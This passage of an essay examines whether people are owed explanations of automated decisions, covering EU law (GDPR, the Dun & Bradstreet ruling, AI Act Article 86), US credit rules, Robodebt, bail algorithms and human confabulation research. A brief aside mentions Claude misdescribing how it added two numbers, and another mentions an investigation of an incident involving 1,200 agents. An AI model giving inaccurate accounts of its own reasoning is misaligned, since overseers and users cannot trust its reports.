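OpenAI built the models, ran the test and kept the transcripts, so one company held nearly all the evidence. The evidence about an ordinary decision is often scattered among several. A bank may buy its scoring software from a vendor that relies on another firm's language model, which runs on a third firm's servers. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Piernot observes that under EU law the organisation that must explain a decision often does not hold the evidence it needs. Its logs tend to show what went into the AI service and what came out, but not the version of the model, the prompt, the documents the system looked up or the thresholds it applied. If the vendor has updated the model by the time our applicant complains, nobody may be able to say which system refused her.

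Solozobov separates the records needed to repeat a decision from those needed to judge it. In his example, a payment gets a fraud score of 0.72, below the 0.75 that would trigger a review, and later turns out to be fraudulent. The model and the input are enough to reproduce the score. To find out what went wrong, an investigator also needs to know which threshold applied, why someone set it at that level for this type of payment, and whether a person could have intervened.

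He groups the necessary records under six headings, including the context of the decision, its logic, and any human override and its timing, and assesses how many each kind of system can supply. Systems that follow written rules supply five almost automatically. Systems that combine a trained model with written rules supply them partially, trained models alone do worse, and agents supply none in full, because they split a decision among many steps and often among several companies. These ratings are one researcher's reasoned judgments under his own scheme, not measurements. The Hugging Face investigation, in which METR recovered most of what happened, suggests that he is too pessimistic about agents that a single company runs and logs. The recovery would have been far harder if the 1,200 agents had belonged to a dozen companies with separate logs and lawyers.

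The bank can deal with much of this through contracts and storage, without understanding the network any better. It can require its vendor to keep each version of the model for as long as customers are entitled to complain. For each decision, it can record the model version, the full input, the score, the threshold and any change staff made. A year later, an auditor could rerun the refusal, then correct the file or change the postcode and see whether the decision changes.

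## What explanation is owed to the person a decision affects?

People want decisions explained for different purposes. An explanation can help a rejected loan applicant find mistakes, such as a stranger's missed payments in her credit file, or challenge a decision that applied a bad rule to correct facts. It also helps her plan, because she can decide whether to pay off a debt or try another bank once she knows what counted against her. People are also more willing to accept an authority's decisions, even unfavourable ones, if the authority explains them.

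An explanation can serve one of these purposes but not another. If the bank tells our applicant that her file shows three missed payments, she can check whether they were hers, but she still won't know why the bank counts payments missed during an illness, or how long they will count.

### An interest in self-advocacy

Vredenburgh gives the fullest moral argument in *The Right to Explanation*. One of her examples is IMPACT, a model that Washington, DC, introduced to evaluate teachers and help decide whom to fire. It was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

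Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. To qualify, it must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, do so better than the alternatives would, and impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject. For the right to explanation, that interest is "informed self-advocacy", which covers having a say in the rules, adjusting one's behaviour to them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes. It matters most in institutions that people can't realistically avoid, such as a welfare office, or lenders in a society where people need credit to carry out their plans.

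To plan, people need what Vredenburgh calls a causal explanation. It gives the relevant rules and what generally brings about the result they reward, such as repaying a loan, rather than what made the model refuse one applicant. Someone who acts on this explanation becomes a better borrower, but someone who knows only the model's proxies might just learn to game them. To contest a decision, people need a normative explanation, which gives the rule and the reasons for thinking it appropriate.

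Vredenburgh argues that evidence of unfairness is not enough, because most people would not recognise it. Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw grounds for a discrimination complaint. An applicant with the same information but no lawyer in the family would probably have done nothing.

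A detailed explanation may be accurate but useless to a layperson, while a simple one may be wrong, and tailoring explanations to everybody would be expensive. Vredenburgh proposes giving people a high-level description of the rules and free experts to help them use it. When Indiana automated its welfare system, claimants received "failure to cooperate" notices and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature was missing. An expert who sees many such cases can also spot patterns that no single claimant could.

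This solution works better for bureaucracies than for neural networks. Vredenburgh says that explanations of algorithms are possible and take few resources to produce, and mentions simple models that imitate complex ones, but Rudin argues that such models are not necessarily faithful to the originals. Vredenburgh allows for cases where only an abstract and somewhat inaccurate explanation is available. In those cases, if the stakes are high and the decision imposes a harm or concerns an entitlement, the right to explanation rules out opaque procedures that give people no chance to understand how to comply. If the decision distributes a benefit, such as one job among many, a rougher explanation may be enough, provided that all the competitors are equally well placed to understand the criteria.

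### Is there really such a right?

*No right to an explanation* argues that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no right to one. It rejects both a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision and a right based on public reason, the idea that those in power owe citizens justifications they can all accept.

One reason to doubt that an explanation is owed is that other protections might serve the same purpose. If our applicant can see her file, have a stranger's missed payments removed and get a new decision, she doesn't need to know how the network used those payments. An audit could find a bias against her neighbourhood that no explanation of her own case would reveal. Vredenburgh agrees that an explanation is useless without an appeals process, but adds that people can't benefit from that process if they can't tell whether they should appeal.

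A harder objection is that requiring explanations can make decisions less accurate. An explanation helps the applicant only if it is true and she, or someone acting for her, can check it. A lender can easily meet both conditions if it fixes its criteria in advance, for instance by lending to anyone who earns over £25,000 and has no missed payments. But often the lender has to discover the best criteria from experience or data. If it must keep to criteria that applicants can check, it may turn down some people who would have repaid.

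A lender may lose accuracy by using a model it can explain, but Rudin's examples suggest that the loss is often small on structured data such as credit records. Lost accuracy is a stronger objection to explainable models in tasks such as reading scans, where patients may reasonably prefer a more accurate diagnosis to a better explanation.

### Opacity as a defect of legitimacy

Both sides of this dispute ask what an individual can claim, whereas Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, asks what makes the public accept a system's authority. He defines legitimacy as the widespread belief, among people subject to a power, that those who hold it exercise it rightfully. An accurate system can lack legitimacy if people can't tell why it acted, because even its correct decisions then look arbitrary to them. Abiri therefore calls opacity "a legitimacy defect". He draws on research which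 finds that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when authorities explain them in ways that show neutrality and respect.

Where explaining every output is infeasible, Abiri would accept published principles about what the model is meant to do, short letters of reasons for decisions with serious consequences, and a predictable way to have a decision reviewed. The philosopher Seth Lazar makes the related demand that people be widely able to know about and challenge governing power. MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy* summarises his worry that opaque systems may make this impossible.

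Abiri's argument gives governments a reason to explain their decisions even if nobody has an individual right to an explanation. But if legitimacy is a matter of what people believe, a reassuring false letter could produce it as well as a true one. The reason for requiring explanations to be true has to come from their other purposes, since a false reason won't help anyone plan ahead, correct an error or challenge a rule.

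### Robodebt, a simple rule that nobody explained

Australia's Robodebt scheme did great harm with a simple rule. To find people who had earned more than they reported while on benefits, the government took each person's annual earnings from tax records, divided them by 26 to get a fortnightly average, and compared that with what the person had reported.

Suppose a woman earns 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no earnings. Averaging spreads her wages over the whole year, so she appears to have earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight. If the benefit were 500 dollars a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned (invented figures), she would seem to have been entitled to nothing. The scheme would then claim back 13 × 500, or 6,500 dollars, that she did not owe.

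The first letters told recipients that their reported income did not match the tax office's records and asked them to confirm or correct it online. The letters did not make clear that the department would average the annual figure if people couldn't supply details such as old payslips. Many recipients therefore received a debt without knowing how it was calculated or what evidence would disprove it.

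The scheme collapsed because it was unlawful. A recipient named Deanna Amato brought a case in the Federal Court, and in November 2019 the government conceded that averaged income could not establish that she owed a debt. It later agreed to refund more than 700 million dollars to over 370,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal".

Vredenburgh uses Robodebt to defend explanations at the level of rules, and the example supports her on this point. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people with irregular work could see what was wrong with their debts without knowing how the system had handled their own case. (She gives the method's divisor as 24, but a year has 26 fortnights.) In Müller's terms the opacity was shallow, since the department could have ended it by explaining the method in one sentence. But that explanation would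 not have made the debts lawful, and each recipient would still have had to find payslips, sometimes from years earlier, to disprove a debt the department had never proved.

### What the GDPR requires

European law comes closest to a general right to explanation. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises, or that the person has explicitly consented to. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

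Neither article contains a right to "an explanation". The word appears in recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* records that lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR created such a right. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since answered much of the question in two cases about credit scores.

The first, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Credit agencies score applicants but don't grant or refuse loans, so an agency could claim it made no decision, while the lender might know nothing about how the score was calculated. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the CJEU held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into or ending a contract. If a bank refuses our applicant mainly because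 an agency scored her 540, the agency owes her information about the logic behind the score. Lawyers can still argue about how much reliance is "strong".

### A phone contract for 10 euros a month

The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a 10-euro-a-month contract to a customer, identified as CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the data protection authority ordered the firm to explain the logic of the assessment, but the firm resisted, citing trade secrecy. The firm had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

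An Austrian court found in 2019 that the firm had broken the law, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that CK had already received enough information. She went to court again. The court's expert thought she should get her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had assigned to her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. He thought she should also get a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The court asked the CJEU what the GDPR required.

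On 27 February 2025 the CJEU ruled that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The organisation must explain the procedure and principles it *actually* applied to a person's data to reach the result. The person must be able to understand which of their data it used and, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and in plain language, and the organisation must give one even if the system is complex.

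Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies these requirements, because neither is concise and intelligible. The information is meant to let the person express a view and contest the decision, which she can't do if she can't understand it. If a bank sent our applicant its network's weights, she would have the same information as the engineer without the engineer's training.

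The CJEU suggested that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. The firm can produce this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual, by running the model again with different data. But one counterfactual may not be enough. If CK had learned that she would have passed at a different address, she would have known that her address mattered, but not which principle made it matter or what other data the firm had used.

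The word "actually" rules out an explanation that is merely plausible. CK, for example, had received an account of the scoring that did not fit the result, and the CJEU said the firm must explain how it reached that result. She can also obtain the credit profile and check her personal data under other parts of the GDPR's rules on access.

### Who gets to see a trade secret

If an organisation believes that the information includes trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that a country can't decide the outcome of that weighing in advance, so it rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret.

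This arrangement also helps with verification, since a judge can look at the formula and other customers' scores, which CK may not be able to see. If the system is a neural network, however, the judge may need an expert to test it.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 86*, gives people a separate right to ask an organisation using a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists the exclusions, including safety components of critical infrastructure and cases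 where other EU law already provides otherwise.

Before the Act was adopted, AlgoSoc asked what this right would add if the GDPR already contained one. Mainly, Article 86 adds coverage of decisions that humans make based on a system's output, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR is limited to solely automated ones. If a loan officer considers the score along with other evidence, our applicant may have no claim to an explanation under the GDPR but have one under Article 86.

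Article 86 requires less in another way. An employer could tell an applicant that the system ranked the applicants, that a recruiter read the top 50 applications, and that she came 83rd. That covers the system's role and perhaps the main elements of the decision, but not why she came 83rd. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer federation, says the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively, which would require the employer to say more.

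### Did the 2026 Omnibus delay the right?

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the AI Act's rules through the AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It delays Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. The Omnibus does not expressly delay the right to explanation, which the European Commission's *Article 86* page places in Chapter IX. That chapter is not on the list of delayed chapters, and the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026.

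The practical effect of Article 86 before December 2027 is nevertheless uncertain. It applies to "high-risk" systems, but most of the Chapter III rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply yet. A company could argue that no Annex III system legally counts as high-risk until they do. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists the systems, and that legislators would have said so if they had wanted to delay her right to an explanation.

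A second provision, the amended Article 111, may matter for longer. It applies the Act to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if the design later changes significantly. Read literally, this could exempt a bank that introduces a credit model in early 2027 from Article 86 until it redesigns the model. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

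People may also not know they have anything to ask about. Article 26(11) requires organisations that use a high-risk system to tell people so, but Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* lists it among the provisions with a grace period.

The AI Omnibus amended the AI Act and two regulations on aviation and machinery, but not Article 22 of the GDPR. The European Commission proposed it as part of a larger package, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* indicates that the rest of the package had not become law. Our applicant's safest claim in the EU is therefore still the one that CK won under the GDPR.

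### Reasons for refused credit in the United States

The United States has no comparable general right, but its older credit law does require explanations. As Vredenburgh notes, lenders must give "principal reasons" for adverse decisions. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, impose this duty whether a person or a machine decided. An applicant who doesn't receive the reasons with the refusal can request them, and the lender can't just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score.

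The duty works well with a scorecard that adds up points. Official guidance allows the lender to pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average. With invented figures:

| Factor | Her points | Average points | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in job | 10 | 35 | 25 |
| Income | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Debt | 30 | 35 | 5 |

The principal reasons would be her time in the job and her income. The lender doesn't have to say how far short she fell or why time in a job should count, so she can't work out what would have got her the loan. CK might learn more about this from a counterfactual.

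A neural network has no such columns. The bank has to use a method such as SHAP to divide the score among the inputs, and different methods can produce different principal reasons for the same refusal. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders in 2022 that a complex algorithm does not excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons. Later administrations can withdraw that guidance, but the duty to give specific reasons is in the statute, which only Congress can change.

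### What Eric Loomis was owed

A Wisconsin judge cited a score from COMPAS, a program whose workings are secret, when sentencing Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his argument in State v. Loomis in 2016, reasoning that he could check the answers that went into the score, most of which came from public records or from him, and could dispute the result in court. But it ruled that judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required sentencing reports that contain such scores to carry written warnings, including one that trade secrecy prevents disclosure of how the program weighs its factors.

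The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, which left the Wisconsin ruling in place. That ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts, although courts elsewhere can follow it.

The warnings tell a judge that nobody in the courtroom knows how the program weighed its factors. They give the defendant nothing to argue with. Loomis could correct a wrong answer, but he could not object that the program counted a correct answer too heavily. The customer refused a phone contract for 10 euros a month has a stronger claim to an explanation than he had. (A defendant in the EU could not simply rely on her case, because separate rules cover personal data in criminal justice.)

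### Which duties can an opaque model meet?

A bank that uses a neural network can meet some of these duties without understanding it any better:

| Duty | Can the bank meet it? |
|---|---|
| Show the applicant her data and correct mistakes | Yes, if it keeps the file |
| Explain the system's role in the decision (Article 86) | Yes, because this concerns the bank's own procedure |
| Say what change in her data would have altered the result | Yes, by running the model again |
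| Give the principal reasons (US credit law) | Only approximately, because methods disagree |
| Explain the principles actually applied (GDPR) | In part, and less well the more complex the model |
| Justify the rule (Vredenburgh's normative explanation) | Usually not |

The GDPR duty is the hardest to judge because the CJEU required explanations to be both faithful and simple. For a credit network with 20 inputs, the bank could list the inputs, describe in general terms what training rewarded, and report several counterfactuals it had tested. A court might well accept that. If a language model reads the applicant's letters and a branch manager's notes, the bank can list every document it supplied but may not be able to tell which ones determined the decision.

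The network fails most clearly when the applicant asks for a justification. The bank can say why it considers debt at all, but if it has found no general rule in the weights, it can't say why the network counts more debt in favour of one applicant and against another. "This pattern predicted repayment in the past" is a reason of sorts, and it may be good enough for a small loan when plenty of other lenders are available. A past pattern is a poor reason for stopping someone's benefits or lengthening a prison sentence. In those cases Vredenburgh's condition seems right, and an agency that can't state the rule it uses should switch to one it can state.

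## Are human decisions any easier to explain?

An agency that replaced its neural network with human staff might still be unable to explain its decisions. A loan officer may refuse an applicant on a hunch, and nobody asks him to explain what happened in his brain. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) therefore see a double standard in many demands for explainable AI.

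The human brain is largely a black box too. A judge can say which factors she considered when sentencing someone and how much weight she gave each, but not how her brain arrived at those weights. Appeal courts accept this and seldom overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible. In everyday life, people explain actions by beliefs and desires, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls taking the "intentional stance". For example, saying that Mary stayed at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house explains her decision perfectly well without any neuroscience.

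Zerilli and colleagues want the same kind of explanation from AI, such as which factors counted most or what change would have altered the result. They support a right to explanation and object only to the idea that explanations should ideally cover the system's inner workings. In 2018 a committee of the UK House of Lords called it unacceptable to deploy AI with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system could give a "full and satisfactory explanation". Zerilli and colleagues fear that such a rule would keep accurate systems out of courts and hospitals, while people who can't meet the same standard continue to make decisions there. Emma Young (2022) reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people object to opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

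The loan applicant can agree with much of this. A tested counterfactual would satisfy her as well as Zerilli and colleagues, and she never wanted a list of weights. But she wants the reasons she gets to be true, so the objection is strongest if people often give false reasons for their own decisions.

### How well people know their own reasons

In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson collected evidence that people are often wrong about why they made a decision. In one experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by citing a cause that seems plausible, not by observing their own thinking.

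The stocking study shows a pattern across a group. Some shoppers would have picked the right-hand pair by chance, so we can't tell which shoppers misreported their reasons. Their denials that position influenced them may even have been partly correct. A shopper who worked from left to right and kept the latest pair unless it seemed worse would end up with the last pair without choosing it for its position.

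In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested individuals' explanations of their own choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. For three pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

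Participants noticed the switch at once in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, they noticed at once in no more than 27% of trials. If we also count trials in which participants said only afterwards that they had noticed something, the total across all conditions was at most 26%. Independent raters found explanations of switched choices as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of unswitched ones. Some explanations could not have been true, as when a participant who had chosen a blonde woman praised dark hair. Others fitted the original choice, as when a participant holding a picture of a solemn woman said she had chosen it for the woman's smile.

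Participants may have noticed the switch but been too polite to say so. According to The Psychologist, Johansson said that interviews after the experiment ruled this out, although participants might have been too polite to admit it in the interviews as well. The effect also appears with other senses. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) switched jams and teas after people had chosen between them, and the tasters detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the switch was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half.

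These experiments prove that people can sincerely invent reasons without noticing. They do not show how often people are wrong about choices they really made, because after a switch no true explanation of the choice in front of them was available. The choices also had no consequences, and many participants had only two or five seconds to look. A loan officer with a file, written criteria and an hour to spare may know his reasons rather better. (Language models have a similar weakness, as Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 showed.)

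Peters (2022) raises the same logical objection in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*. People are often mistaken about their motives, but it doesn't follow that their decisions are never more transparent than a machine's.

### What else people can offer

Peters adds that giving a reason can change what a person does next. If a loan officer tells an applicant that he refused her because she had been in her job for under six months, he is likely to feel bound to apply the same rule to the next applicant. He may have invented the reason, but it now helps to predict his decisions. LIME, by contrast, can list the important features for a neural network without changing the network. This difference is real, but giving a reason helps later applicants more than the one already refused, and some officers will ignore what they said last week.

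In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts that people may be as opaque as machines but argues that their opacity is safer. Human brains evolved slowly and are much alike, so people have long experience of how other people go wrong. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different goals. A prejudiced loan officer will probably be prejudiced in a familiar way, whereas a network may disadvantage the same people in a new way, such as through a combination of purchases that nobody would think to check. Hill's claim is about degree, and it would weaken if one kind of AI system stayed in use long enough for people to learn its typical errors.

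People who share the same psychology can still make different mistakes in the same cases. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their loan officers err independently, a creditworthy applicant who tries all ten has a one in ten billion chance of being refused everywhere. If all ten lenders use the same model, her chance is 10%. Real loan officers share prejudices, so the difference would be smaller, but another officer might still judge her application differently.

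Zerilli and colleagues reply that some human decisions also affect millions of people, such as a supreme court ruling that binds a whole country. They argue that high stakes justify a stricter standard for both humans and machines. That seems right, but a supreme court publishes its reasoning, and lawyers then spend years criticizing it. A lender that rents a model may have no comparable reasoning to publish.

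People also work within institutions that question, overrule and sometimes dismiss them. Peters cites the philosopher Maclure, who thinks such checks can make up for the limits of individual reasoning. Zerilli and colleagues are less convinced, because appeals are restricted and research suggests that prejudicial publicity affects both judges and juries. They also argue that a machine doesn't need the threat of punishment, because it has no selfish motive to resist. But the company that sells the machine does have selfish motives, and a court can hold the company responsible only if somebody can find out what the machine did.

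Other defenders of a double standard argue that engineers need to understand a machine's design to repair it. In 2018 a Boeing 737 Max crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, after its control software received a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The software did, in a sense, "believe" the nose was too high, but Boeing could not have learned from that explanation that it should stop relying on one sensor. Nobody can rewire a judge's brain after a bad decision, but a manufacturer can change a machine's design and is responsible for it.

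This is a good argument for giving investigators more than reasons, but it doesn't follow that the person affected needs to be given the design as well. An article on Verfassungsblog recommends that public agencies keep the standard of explanation that already applies to human decisions, even when an algorithm helped make the decision. The agency would remain fully responsible and have to answer questions in ordinary language.

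### Rerunning the decision

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm makes the decision than when a person does, because investigators can change one fact about a candidate and run the algorithm again. They can't run the same test on a manager, who would remember the first version and know why they were asking.

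In one example, a property company has hired fewer women than men and says that the men had more work experience. If managers chose by general impression, a court may never learn whether experience was the real reason or an excuse they came up with later. The managers may not know either. If an algorithm chose, experts could change each applicant's sex and see whether the result changed. Even if it didn't, they could look at what the company had trained the algorithm to predict, such as sales in an employee's first year, and might find that this target put women at a disadvantage. If predicting sales over two years would remove the disadvantage at little cost to the company, the company would struggle to defend its choice of target.

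Researchers can run a version of this test on a large group of people. Chicago Booth describes an experiment in which employers received résumés with names that sounded either white or African American, and the white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks. That is strong evidence of discrimination across the group, but it can't show whether a particular employer would have called a particular applicant under another name, which is what an applicant in a lawsuit wants to know.

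The advantage depends on keeping records. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues want the law to require companies to keep the training data and every component of the algorithm, and warn that without such rules discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. Rerunning a model, like any counterfactual test, also doesn't explain the rule the model follows. Still, it is reasonable to expect a bank to rerun its model even though it can't rerun its loan officer, because this higher standard is so much easier to meet with a model.

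### Judges and an algorithm on the same defendants

A study of bail shows how hard it is to find out how people make decisions. In New York, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Under state law, the decision should depend only on the risk that the defendant will not return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained an algorithm to predict that risk, using records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The algorithm combines many decision trees, each of which sorts defendants by a series of questions about facts such as past arrests.

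Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56.3% failed to appear in court. The judges might have known the risk but been reluctant to jail people, so Kleinberg and colleagues compared strict judges with lenient ones. Cases go to whichever judge is on duty, so both kinds see similar defendants. If strict judges ranked defendants correctly, they would jail everyone a lenient judge jails, then the riskiest of the rest. Instead, the extra people they jailed came from the whole range of risk. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, the stricter ones jailed 13.0 percentage points more defendants and cut failures to appear by 18.7%. If they had jailed defendants in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same cut by jailing only 6.3 percentage points more.

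Kleinberg and colleagues then ran a simulation in which every decision followed the algorithm's ranking. With the same number of releases, failures to appear fell by 24.7%. With the same rate of failures, the city could have jailed 41.8% fewer people. The ranking could also reduce racial disparities. These figures are less certain than the comparison of judges, because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers had to estimate this from released defendants with similar records. If judges had jailed people for good reasons that the records leave out, the simulation would overstate the algorithm's benefits. The results held up under fairly extreme assumptions about such hidden reasons, but the simulation did not test the ranking in a working court.

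Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a second algorithm to predict the *judges'* decisions, then used it to release defendants in order, starting with those the judges were most likely to release. This produced much better results than the judges' actual decisions. When judges departed from their usual pattern, perhaps because of their mood or a defendant's appearance, their decisions were therefore worse on average. A judge is unlikely to mention her mood in her reasons, and she may not know that it mattered. In a later paper on bail, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang similarly found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

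### Can reliability replace explanation?

If an opaque algorithm predicts better than judges who give reasons, perhaps a court should ask for proof that it works rather than an explanation. The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known argument of this kind in 2019, using examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers are still uncertain how lithium stabilizes mood. London argued that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine, explaining a result can matter less than producing it and checking that it is accurate.

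Explanations can even do harm by making a bad treatment convincing. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because they often came before sudden death. The reasoning was plausible, but in a randomised trial reported in 1989, patients on two of these drugs died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo.

Durán and Jongsma developed the argument in 2021 under the name "computational reliabilism". On this view, a doctor is justified in believing an algorithm's result if the algorithm is usually right. Evidence that it is usually right includes tests of the software, comparison with real cases, a record of past successes and failures, and expert judgment. None of this evidence requires seeing inside the model. Durán and Jongsma do not conclude that the doctor should simply act on the result, because the right treatment also depends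 on what the patient wants.

An old objection to reliabilism is that a process can be reliable for one group of cases and unreliable for another. A model might be right about 95% of a hospital's patients but only 70% of those with a rare condition. The doctor needs to know which figure applies to her patient, but she may not know that the patient has the condition. Similarly, the Go program KataGo had an excellent record despite its weakness against rings of stones. Someone who understands how a model works has a better chance of guessing where it will be less reliable than its record suggests.

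The argument also works only if someone can measure the outcome, which can be harder than it looks. Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 how models trained to predict deaths from pneumonia had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true in the records, because hospitals had sent those patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger. The researchers noticed only because one of the models consisted of readable rules. Drug trials avoid this kind of mistake by assigning treatments at random, but banks don't usually lend at random to find out who repays.

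A good record is also little evidence of future performance if conditions change. A hospital may buy a new scanner, or a recession may alter who can repay a loan. Kleinberg and colleagues tested their algorithm on a later period than the one it had learned from, but New York changed its bail laws in 2020, and we can't be sure from results under the old laws how well the algorithm would do under the new ones.

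Finally, people have to agree on what the system should achieve. A doctor and a patient normally both want the patient to recover, but a bank and an applicant want different things from a credit model. Bail falls between these cases. New York's judges are supposed to consider only whether the defendant will return, while judges in many other states must also consider public safety, and some people would put more weight on racial equality than on either. Kleinberg and colleagues partly address this disagreement, since the algorithm's ranking reduced every category of crime they examined, including violent crime.

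Even a reliable prediction may not be enough to justify a decision. Of the released defendants in the riskiest 1%, nearly 44% came back to court. A rule that jailed everyone in that group could be more accurate than the judges and still jail many people who would have returned. A defendant can't refuse jail the way a patient can refuse an unexplained drug, and the algorithm's average accuracy gives him nothing to dispute. If a simple model predicts failures to appear about as well, as Rudin would expect with records like these, the court should use it so that the defendant can at least see which rule put him in jail.

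## Does automating decisions take agency away from people?

A person has agency over a matter if she can settle it by her own reasons, or direct and correct whoever settles it. Many writers fear that automation is taking this ability away. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have agency over a matter only if they decide it themselves or can direct and correct whoever does.
2. To direct and correct decisions, people must be able to understand, predict or check them.
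3. Opaque systems prevent people from doing any of these.
4. Opaque systems are making more and more decisions.
5. Therefore, people's agency over these matters is shrinking.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because agency can shrink only where people had some to begin with, and a loan applicant never decided her own application. If the loan officer used to refuse people on hunches that nobody could question, she loses no agency when a neural network replaces him. So the argument needs the further premise that people could direct or correct these decisions before machines made them. That premise has to specify which people, because the applicant, the officer, the bank's managers and the public can gain or lose agency separately.

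### Danaher on rule by algorithm

Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* applies the argument to government. He defines an algocracy as a system of governance in which computer algorithms collect and organise the data behind decisions, and so limit what the people in the system can do. This can happen without computers seizing power. Danaher thinks people's inability to follow the reasoning behind decisions is at least as serious as the secret collection of personal data, the subject of much of the public debate.

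Danaher argues that a public procedure is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by limiting both. He modelled this argument on the philosopher David Estlund's discussion of "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. If good outcomes were all that made a procedure legitimate, we should give power to the experts or algorithms most likely to produce them. Danaher thinks that procedures matter as well as outcomes, so a more accurate system can still be less legitimate.

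Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to any shelf with space, next to unrelated goods. The workers know that this saves space, but they can't find anything without the software, so they follow the route it plots. He fears that, by adopting useful systems one at a time, public administration will come to depend on software in the same way.

He also considers an algorithm that picks taxpayers for audit. In his view, respecting citizens as equals requires that they can scrutinise the factors it uses, though not in fine detail. Knowing only that it looks for likely evaders isn't enough. This example seems less troubling than he suggests, because what a taxpayer owes still depends on published law, and she can dispute the bill. An audit is still a burden, and someone should check that it doesn't fall unfairly on one group. An opaque system that calculated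 the bill would be a much clearer case of what he fears.

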